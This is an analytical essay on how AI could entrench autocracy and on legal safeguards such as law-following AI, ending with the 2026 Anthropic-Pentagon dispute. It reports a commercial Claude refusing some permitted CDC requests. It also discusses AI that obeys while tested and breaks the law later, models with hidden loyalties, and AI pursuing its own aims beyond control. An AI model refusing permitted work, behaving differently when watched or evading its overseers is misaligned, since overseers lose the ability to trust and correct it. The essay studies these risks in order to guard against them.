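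Norms might protect people even if rulers no longer depend on them. Politicians, judges and company owners who sincerely believe in equal rights may respect them even when they could get away with violating them. Women's suffrage shows that changing values can win rights without a credible threat of revolution. But on Acemoglu and Robinson's account, this happened where the concession cost the rich little. Supporting an entire population that did no paid work could cost the rich a great deal, although AI might also make them wealthy enough not to mind.

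Carvalho fears that norms depend on contact between classes. A feudal lord lived among the stewards, clerks and blacksmiths who served his estate, and he had customary duties towards them. An owner served entirely by machines might rarely meet anyone poorer, and could lose much of the sympathy that now supports the welfare state. This is speculative, and plenty of people care about strangers they will never meet. Democracy has also survived the end of conscription, which suggests that rights can last at least half a century after one of their original causes has gone.

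But norms can also weaken while rulers still need people. In 2025 the American government relied on human workers, soldiers and officials about as much as in 2024, yet V-Dem recorded a sharp fall in legislative constraints on the president.

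## Autocratic lock-in: what would make a dictatorship last

Premise 5 is that AI could make the loss of democracy very hard to reverse. The extreme case is autocratic lock-in, in which a regime's chance of ending stays tiny year after year. Democratic decline, coups and long dictatorships can all happen without lock-in. Poland's democracy declined after 2015, but voters removed the governing party in 2023. Wolfgang Kapp's coup in Berlin lasted four days. A dictatorship can also last for decades by luck. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, but if every dictatorship had a 5 percent chance of falling each year, about one in 55 would still last that long.

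*What is lock-in?* offers several definitions. The closest to the one used here counts a feature of the world as locked in if it will very probably persist for a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), define lock-in as a change from nobody being able to tell how some feature of society will turn out in the long run to only a few outcomes remaining likely. The philosopher William MacAskill adds, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), that lock-in can occur even when people are able to change course. For example, a ruler might be free to restore elections but never want to.

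### The arithmetic of survival

If a regime has the same chance $h$ of ending every year, its chance of lasting $n$ years is

$$(1-h)^n$$

Small differences in $h$ matter enormously over a century:

| Chance of ending each year | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | almost never |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 37% |

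Most real dictatorships belong near the top of this table. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They count a regime as ending when the basic rules about who can lead the country change, so a regime can continue when a dictator's son succeeds him. The median regime lasted 14 years, which implies a risk of ending of about 5 percent a year. The yearly risk was about 2 percent for monarchies and about 13 percent for military regimes.

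However, more than half of these breakdowns led to another autocracy, as when Iranians overthrew the shah in 1979. By a common measure that ignores such changes, the median period of unbroken autocracy was 28 years. That implies about a 2.4 percent chance of autocracy ending in any given year and an 8 percent chance of it lasting a century. This measure is more relevant to premise 5, which concerns the loss of democracy rather than the fate of any one dictator.

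The risk also varies from year to year, so a ruler who wants to last a century has to survive unusually dangerous years as well as typical ones. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) uses data on more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies. In a typical year between 1880 and the First World War, 1 to 5 percent of regimes broke down, compared with about 20 percent in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe.

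On the other hand, a ruler can use each year in power to make the next one safer. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and gives the example of a world government that is secure for 10 years, uses them to secure another 20, and then uses those to secure 40. Suppose a regime's risk of falling starts at 5 percent a year and halves every decade. It then has about a 36 percent chance of lasting a century and almost the same chance of lasting forever, because nearly all the danger comes in the first few decades. The point of no return could therefore come while the regime still looks fragile.

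### How dictatorships have ended

Svolik (2012) distinguishes two threats to dictators, one from the people they rule and the other from the elites they rule with. The elites have been far more dangerous. Of 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, elites removed about two-thirds and popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

Regimes often survive the loss of a leader, so how they end differs somewhat from how leaders leave power. *Paths to Power*, Majalla's review of a later book by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, reports that about a third of autocracies end in a coup and a quarter in an election. The rest fall to uprisings, rebels or invaders, or change their own rules.

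A dictatorship with a 5 percent risk of ending each year has a 0.6 percent chance of lasting a century. These shares suggest that if AI prevented every coup and affected nothing else, the yearly risk would fall to 3.3 percent and the chance of lasting a century would rise to 3.4 percent. If AI also prevented every election defeat, the chance would be about 12 percent. Even that estimate may be too high, because a ruler who no longer fears a coup may govern badly enough to provoke an uprising.

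Of the ways dictatorships end, coups are probably the one AI could reduce most. Muammar al-Qaddafi took over Libya in 1969 with a few allies and 48 rounds of ammunition. Automating an army would leave plotters fewer disgruntled officers to recruit, and AI could monitor those who remained. But coups had already become rarer without AI. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz) links this to the end of the Cold War, after which military regimes fell from 38 percent of autocracies to less than 10 percent. Popular revolts removed a growing share of autocrats.

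Elections end a dictatorship only if someone makes the ruler accept the result. When Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum in Chile in 1988, he sought emergency powers, but the other members of his junta refused to support him. A ruler with an AI workforce might not need such support. Better forecasts could also help rulers avoid holding votes they would lose.

Geddes and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of uncoerced breakdowns of dictatorships led to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of those that involved a coup, uprising, rebellion or invasion. But rulers often negotiate their exit because they fear something worse, so if AI made it hopeless to remove them by force, it could also end many negotiated exits. Personalist dictators, who face few limits from a party or army, already have good reason to hold on, since 69 percent of those who lost power went into exile,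 went to prison or died.

A regime usually survives its dictator's natural death. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that the regime was still intact a year later in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent when a leader left in another way. An expert in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) put the figure at about 80 percent for personalist dictatorships. This is partly because the regimes of dictators who die in office were probably stable already. According to Good Authority, these dictators had ruled for an average of 16 years, against seven for other departing leaders.

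AI that extended a ruler's life would therefore remove only a small part of the risk to the regime, but it might do more to preserve the ruler's policies. The Communist parties of the Soviet Union and China stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, but their successors ended the worst terror and, in China, dismantled much of the economic system.

AI would do less to prevent defeat in war. Domestic surveillance would not have saved Nazi Germany from the Allied armies. Nuclear weapons already make some dictatorships very dangerous to invade, and AI could strengthen either attackers or defenders. AI could, however, make a dictatorship more stable by making it rich. Djuve and colleagues found that low incomes and slow growth make regimes more likely to break down.

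### What surveillance has achieved so far

The best evidence on AI and unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news data on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly 3 million government contracts. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest.

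To test whether facial recognition reduced unrest, the economists used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which local officials can't control. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than elsewhere. The AI companies produced about 49 percent more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before. Repression therefore helped to pay for better AI, some of which the companies exported.

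The weather was random, but places that bought more cameras may also have had more police, or officials who were better at preventing protests in other ways. The study is good evidence that facial recognition helps local governments suppress unrest, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2021) compares changes in Chinese counties that had introduced digital surveillance with changes in counties that had not yet done so. Surveillance led to more spending on public security and more arrests of political activists, but fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can't identify its opponents has to keep everyone fairly content. Once it knows who they are, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. This supports Drago and Laine's fear that future rulers won't follow Oman's example of winning support through public services.

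*The Digital Dictators* (2020), by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Joseph Wright, reports that 37 of 91 dictatorships collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors used more digital repression on average. But secure, well-funded regimes can also afford more surveillance, so this comparison can't show how much the technology affected their survival.

Newer AI is spreading through the same institutions. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with a tool for finding protests against China on Western social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) describes AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons, and language models that help censor images. These reports show what governments and their suppliers are trying to do, but don't measure how well it works.

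The older studies probably understate what AI can now do for a police force. Facial recognition can pick someone out of a crowd, but it can't read a million conversations and work out who is organising a strike. But the studies may also overstate what surveillance can do for a regime. Much Chinese unrest is about wages or land, and preventing a local protest is easier than surviving a national crisis. In November 2022, people in heavily monitored Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns. Police traced many of them afterwards, but the government dropped most of its Covid rules within about two weeks. (The protests may not have been the main reason.)

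Surveillance could not save East Germany's dictatorship when its officials were unwilling to order a massacre. The secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informers in a country of 16 million. On 9 October 1989, around 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities knew the march was coming and had assembled thousands of armed men, but local leaders held them back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Nobody has yet been able to study a regime in which AI both finds the protesters and controls the weapons.

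### The case for a dictatorship that never ends

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI as capable as people at all kinds of thinking would make it technically possible for institutions built on it to lock in almost any goals and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions change partly because each generation of officials understands their purpose differently, but software can preserve a detailed set of goals exactly and keep copying it.

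MacAskill sets out how a country that dominated the world might do this:

1. Train an AI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give it control of the police and army, including the power to stop anyone building a rival AI force.
3. Store copies in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. Regularly consult the original version to check whether later ones have drifted from their goals.

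The third step is the easiest to believe. If each of ten copies had an independent 1 percent chance of destruction in a given year, the chance of losing all ten that year would be $0.01^{10}$, or one in a hundred billion billion. But copying doesn't protect against a flaw in the original, because every copy would have it. The fourth step has a similar weakness. The original could detect a change in goals, but it couldn't tell whether it had interpreted a vague clause as the founders intended.

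MacAskill also describes more speculative methods. Stalin might have trained an AI to imitate his personality and filled the government and army with copies of it. A future ruler could design AI citizens who sincerely approved of the regime, and perhaps also shape the preferences of human children. The ruler might then need little surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. Eventually scientists might run out of major inventions, and regimes would no longer face upheaval from new technology.

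The same methods could preserve a liberal constitution, so lock-in need not favour autocracy. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that someone will gain very lasting control over the future this century, but he isn't confident that the necessary events will happen. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could produce societies that remain stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called this one of the weakest parts of his case and his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

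The economist Bryan Caplan reached a related conclusion without relying on AI. He argued that past totalitarian regimes ended through military defeat or through successors who lost faith in the system. In Econlib (2005), he wrote that such regimes need loyal successors to last, but have to expose those successors to outside ideas to keep up with freer rivals. He therefore feared any technology that solved the problem of succession, and any move towards world government.

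Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand (Econlib, 2008). His essay *The Totalitarian Threat* lowers this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 percent if only one remains. Caplan admits these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much his argument depends on competition from other countries. AI could make that competition less of a threat to a dictatorship. If AI did a country's research, its ruler could keep up with rivals without letting the next generation of leaders study abroad.

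### Reasons a locked-in regime might still fall

Dictators get bad information because officials tell them what they want to hear. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. AI could measure crops from satellite images without relying on officials. It would have more trouble measuring opinion, because people who know that the government reads their messages hide what they think. If a ruler punishes bad news, developers may also train the AI to avoid giving it. The Communist Party survived the famine and still governs China, so false information doesn't reliably shorten a dictatorship, though it clearly makes its rule worse.

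A dictator who replaced soldiers with AI would still depend on whoever could change its instructions, and those people could turn on him, as the head of South Korea's intelligence service did when he shot Park Chung-hee dead in October 1979. A few engineers might be able to carry out a coup that once took several battalions. The dictator could require three people to approve every change. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of turning disloyal in a given year, the chance of all three doing so that year would be 0.0008 percent. But conspirators persuade each other, so their choices wouldn't be independent, and the dictator would still have to trust someone to check the system for hidden loyalties.

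This is a strong objection to a permanent ruler, but a weaker one to permanent autocracy. Within two months of Park's death, another general, Chun Doo-hwan, had seized control of the army, and South Koreans didn't freely elect a president until 1987. Someone who took over an AI police force could use it as the previous ruler did.

**Rival states.** Foreign pressure can bring down many regimes at once. Geddes and colleagues report that of the 16 communist countries in 1988, five had ceased to exist within a few years, one had fallen to warlords and five had become democracies. The old regime survived in the other five, including China and North Korea. Rivals can also limit a dictatorship's access to AI. A country that rents its models from abroad could lose them overnight, as European users did in June 2026.

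Foreign pressure would be unlikely to end a dictatorship if one autocracy dominated the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that no country could threaten another. Other states may also prefer a stable dictatorship to chaos next door, or sell it the tools of repression.

Dissidents could use AI to translate leaflets, plan protests and expose corruption. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, making it easier for both sides to organise makes a balance between them easier to reach. But an opposition movement has to reach large numbers of people, which makes it visible, while the police may need to arrest only a few organisers. Governments can order AI companies to report suspicious users, though they would find it harder to monitor models that people run on their own computers. The evidence so far is much better on how AI helps police than on how it helps protesters.

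The argument that AI could make a dictatorship permanent depends on developers being able to give AI exactly the goals a ruler wants, and on the AI keeping those goals for centuries. Nobody can yet guarantee this, even for current models. A ruler's AI enforcement system might refuse orders, follow them too literally or pursue its own aims. That could end the dictatorship without restoring democracy, since an AI outside the ruler's control might have no reason to hold elections.

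### Which conditions must hold together

For an autocracy to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, its total risk must stay around 0.1 percent a year. Several conditions would have to hold at the same time:

- AI replaces the soldiers, police and officials who could refuse orders, or monitors them so closely that they can't act together.
- Nobody who builds, repairs or updates the AI can turn it against the regime, and the AI itself keeps obeying.
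- Power passes to successors who want to preserve the system, or the ruler never has to hand it over.
- The economy keeps supporting the regime even if people refuse to work.
- Other countries can't overthrow the regime or don't want to.

The risks that each of these conditions will fail add up. If all five contributed equally, each could bring down the regime only about once in 5,000 years. Coups alone have ended autocracies at a rate of roughly 1.7 percent a year, or once in 60 years. If AI eliminated four of the five risks but left the other at 1 percent a year, the regime would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, but a 61 percent chance of lasting 50 years. By then, most of the adults who lost their vote would have died.

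## Legal limits on AI that works for the state

If AI replaced officials, whether it refused illegal orders would depend on how developers and governments designed it. Suppose a president's aide tells a tax official to audit the owner of a critical newspaper. American law makes that request a crime and requires the official to report it to an inspector general. A human official might refuse, call a journalist or delay the audit. An AI agent in the same job could open the audit within seconds.

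### What refusal, leaks and delay have done

Richard Nixon's White House tried something similar in 1972. Its counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the tax agency, Johnnie Walters, a list of the president's political opponents to investigate. The Treasury secretary, George Shultz, told Walters to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in a safe. In 1971 Nixon had also demanded a burglary at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, but his aides never carried it out. Mark Felt, the FBI's second-in-command, helped expose the Watergate scandal by talking to The Washington Post.

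An illegal order that needs many people's help is likely to reach someone who objects. If 100 officials have to take part and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

Officials influence one another, so the chance that at least one refuses an order is lower than if each decided independently, and a single refusal may not stop the order. But if 100 copies of one AI model did the officials' work, they would probably all obey or all refuse.

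Staff can also obstruct lawful orders. In 2019 Donald Trump agreed to leave only about 200 troops in north-eastern Syria. His envoy James Jeffrey later admitted that officials had played "shell games" to hide how many were there. These unelected officials were obstructing an elected president. The "unitary executive" theory holds that the president alone must control the whole executive branch. Its supporters appeal to this kind of electoral accountability, according to Bhagwat and Brownstein in *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight*. They have a point about lawful orders, and obedient AI might even make government more democratic in such cases. But the same obedience would be dangerous if it extended to illegal orders.

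### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents that are loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their boss into trouble.

Existing law would do little to restrain an AI agent that breaks the law for the state. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who needs daily medicine to prevent permanent damage to their eyesight. A warden who wants to punish the prisoner forges a doctor's note to stop the treatment. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might be unable to sue anyone. The federal statute that allows such suits covers only a "person", the medical staff may not be liable because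 the agent deceived them, and the state may be immune. The threat of losing a job or going to prison also would not deter the agent.

Law-following agents would have legal duties but no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues don't think the agents need to follow every law, and care most about the constitution, core criminal law and basic rules on compensating people for harm. Developers wouldn't have to translate these laws into code, because AI can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts.

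An AI agent would have to pass a test of whether it follows the law before it could take a sensitive government job. Courts could cancel orders that came from an AI agent that would break the law if told to. Congress could also require the government's AI agents to run on chips that reject uncertified agents.

Tests may not show whether an AI agent will keep obeying the law, since it might comply while examiners are watching and break the law later. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can make legal compliance last. Banning AI agents from government would avoid this problem, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a broad ban would be wise, because it would deprive people of better public services and the government may need trustworthy AI to supervise other AI.

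### When the law is unclear

An agent also has to decide how sure it must be before it refuses. Let $p$ be the chance that an order is illegal, $H$ the harm from obeying an illegal order and $B$ the harm from refusing a lawful one. Refusing does less harm on average if

$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If the two harms are equal, as they might be for a small benefit payment, the agent should refuse when the order is more likely illegal than not. If obeying an illegal order would be 99 times worse, as it might be for an order to shoot at a crowd, the agent should refuse when the chance of illegality is above 1 percent. Somebody still has to estimate those harms, and a government that wanted obedient agents could set $H$ too low.

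The agent's estimate of $p$ depends on whose interpretation of the law the agent uses. If it relies on its own, it may reach eccentric conclusions and act on them in thousands of cases. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, as long as it ignores the possibility of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon. But courts never rule on many of the rules that bind the executive. And if every agent followed the latest ruling, a single district judge could change how the whole government behaved.

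The president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In 2002 that office told the CIA that waterboarding prisoners would not be torture. An AI agent that had to accept the office's opinions would not have objected. A law-following agent therefore limits the president much less if the president also decides what the law means.

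O'Keefe and colleagues cite a suggestion that military AI could stay out of a constitutional crisis in which the law is truly ambiguous and leave the matter to human soldiers. This would work only while the military still has enough human soldiers to handle the crisis.

### How AI could strengthen a president

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein fears that AI could give presidents far more control over the executive branch, even without a coup. He made this argument in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture at the University of Toledo (Rozenshtein, 2025). He told Executive Functions that he was thinking of AI from the next three to five years, not superintelligence. He argues that the real limit on presidents "has always been practical, not constitutional" (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026).

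A president appoints about 4,000 people to direct roughly two million civilian employees and can't know what most of them are doing, which limits the president's control in practice. A summary by the Law and Technology Workshop describes how AI could act as a "cognitive proxy" for the president, monitoring agencies and inserting the president's preferences into countless decisions. If each employee made ten decisions a day and AI could check each decision for a cent, checking all 20 million would cost $200,000 a day.

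Legal limits on presidential control have weakened as well. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission and other "independent" agencies without cause, according to Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026).

Much of this extra control could be lawful, so a law-following agent wouldn't prevent it. A president is allowed to tell agencies which lawful policies to prefer. The agent may also miss selective enforcement. If it handles one tax audit at a time and each taxpayer has made a suspicious claim, it may have no reason to refuse any of the audits, even if someone chose all the taxpayers for criticising the president.

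In May 2026, O'Keefe and Rozenshtein published a research agenda on the problem with Christoph Winter, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*. They warn that AI will eventually take over work now done by federal employees.

### Safeguards and the people who enforce them

Forethought proposes most of the safeguards below as protection against AI-enabled coups. Bullock, Hammond and Krier also recommend technical safeguards, human oversight and regulation that can adapt quickly. All these measures need someone to enforce them, and a ruler may be able to replace or pressure that person.

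| Safeguard | Whose power it limits | Who enforces it | What happens if the enforcer is captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against AI loyal to one person | Heads of state, generals and company leaders | Developers and government buyers | Buyers waive the rules for their leader |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Developers and anyone who tampers with their models | Independent testers | Testers approve a compromised model, and people trust it more |
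| Several independent suppliers | Any single supplier | Procurement officials | Officials choose only suppliers that accept every demand |
| Access to advanced AI for legislatures and courts | The executive and AI companies | Legislators, through laws and budgets | The ruling party keeps the access for itself |
| Logs open to outside review | Officials who instruct the AI | Inspectors, judges and opposition legislators | Reviewers ignore the logs or help to hide them |
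| Human oversight | Agency heads and software designers | Agencies and the courts | Staff approve whatever the AI recommends |
| Regulation that adapts quickly | Anyone using AI in ways old rules don't cover | Regulators | The government relaxes the limits on itself |

Forethought proposes putting rules about loyalty in government contracts and in the documents that describe how a model should behave. It also wants AI that helps build other AI systems to refuse to give them hidden loyalties. Under its proposals, government AI shouldn't serve a political party's interests, and no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.

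Auditors looking for hidden loyalties would need to see the training data and code as well as the finished model. The company developing the model would also have to protect it from its own senior executives, who have the best opportunity to tamper with it.

Buying AI from several suppliers protects an army against secretly disloyal systems only if the loyal systems would resist the disloyal ones. If each supplier has an independent 5 percent chance of selling a disloyal system, an army that buys everything from one supplier has a 5 percent chance of getting one. If it buys equally from four, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to about 19 percent, but the chance that three or more are falls to about 0.05 percent. Using several suppliers doesn't help at all if a president orders every supplier to make the same change.

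Legislatures and courts need expert staff in addition to capable AI. A committee investigating an agency, for example, would need AI good enough to examine the agency's systems and staff who could understand the results. Forethought recommends building this expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

Human oversight can become a formality. If an official has to approve 10,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, each one gets less than three seconds. Bullock, Hammond and Krier want the oversight to be meaningful, which would require giving officials enough time and information to disagree with the AI. Officials would then approve fewer decisions, so agencies under pressure to save money may resist.

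The tax official in the example would have reported the illegal request to an inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. Eight of them sued, and a judge later found that he had broken the law in dismissing them but did not reinstate them. It would be harder for one person to suppress reports of refused orders if the reports also went to opposition legislators and a court.

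Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still expects them to reduce the risk substantially, because one person can't remove all of them, and some leaders may consider a coup only if they see an easy opportunity. Leaders who don't know who will hold power next also have a reason to support the safeguards. These arguments for acting early are reasonable, but they are much weaker once a leader controls the enforcers.

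### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether an AI supplier could impose its own limits. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

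In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats seem contradictory, because the first implies that the company is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

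Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic at all. The Department of Defense formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026) in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

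Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

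On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other statute, a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the same two judges had stressed how unpredictable AI is at the hearing in May. The third judge, Karen Henderson, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach and dissented in September.

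Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the courts deferred to the executive to very different degrees. Lin examined whether the government really believed its security argument. She noted that, the day after the designation, a Pentagon official had told Anthropic "we are very close here" about a contract. The appeals court gave the Pentagon more room to judge the risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words point to different threats.

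Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon is moving its classified AI work away from Anthropic without waiting for a final ruling. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the company's exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges gave less weight to the company's financial losses than to the danger of interfering in procurement during a war. By September the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of the work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning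 from an Anthropic researcher*. It expected to move the rest by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A ruling in Anthropic's favor would now come too late to prevent most of the change.

### A private veto or a missing check

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more calmly that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that a supplier of critical AI shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses. This objection is serious because voters can't remove Anthropic's executives.

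A supplier's limits can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said Anthropic had wanted the military to call and ask permission for exceptions to its limits.

But the disputed limits were only terms in a contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, see how the Pentagon used Claude, or switch off a deployed model. The Pentagon could find other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with it at about the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed. A company would have much more power if it trained the limits into the model, and more still if it could disable the model remotely. An elected government has good reason to refuse to depend on a weapon that a private company can switch off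 remotely, but a published condition that the government can decline is a far smaller threat to democracy.

Punishing the supplier is more worrying. A company that refuses to help with surveillance is in a similar position to Walters when he locked Nixon's list away. Few companies will refuse if they risk losing every customer that also works for the military. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic's petition makes this argument. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, also argues that the ruling makes contractors' position more uncertain.

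Even if the government can't punish suppliers, they are a weak check on it, because it needs only one that will agree. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If all the leading companies refused, they could stop the government, but then a few executives would be deciding defence policy.

### What Congress could settle

Law-following AI would not have resolved the dispute over Claude, because Anthropic's objection was partly that the law allowed too much. An agent that refused every illegal order and carried out every lawful one would have given the Pentagon the "all lawful uses" it wanted.

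American agencies already buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could turn that data into profiles of almost everyone. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes the general problem that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Congress could require a warrant for this kind of analysis and specify which decisions to use lethal force must involve a human. Voters would have more say over these limits than they do over a contract between a company and the Pentagon.

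Congress could also let suppliers refuse particular uses without any penalty beyond losing the contract. It could specify whose interpretation of the law the government's own AI agents follow and who receives a report when they refuse an order. It could let people, such as the prisoner denied medicine, sue the government when an AI agent violates their rights. Europe has a similar gap because, as Constantin notes, the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely.

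The Supreme Court might reject some of these limits. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether agents that can refuse the president's interpretation of the law would intrude on presidential authority, and the decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* creates a real danger that the Court would say they do. Congress might have clearer authority to refuse to pay for agents that haven't passed independent tests, but a president could veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Enforcing even a good law would depend on someone discovering when the government broke it, which will be easier while agencies still employ people who can tell Congress.
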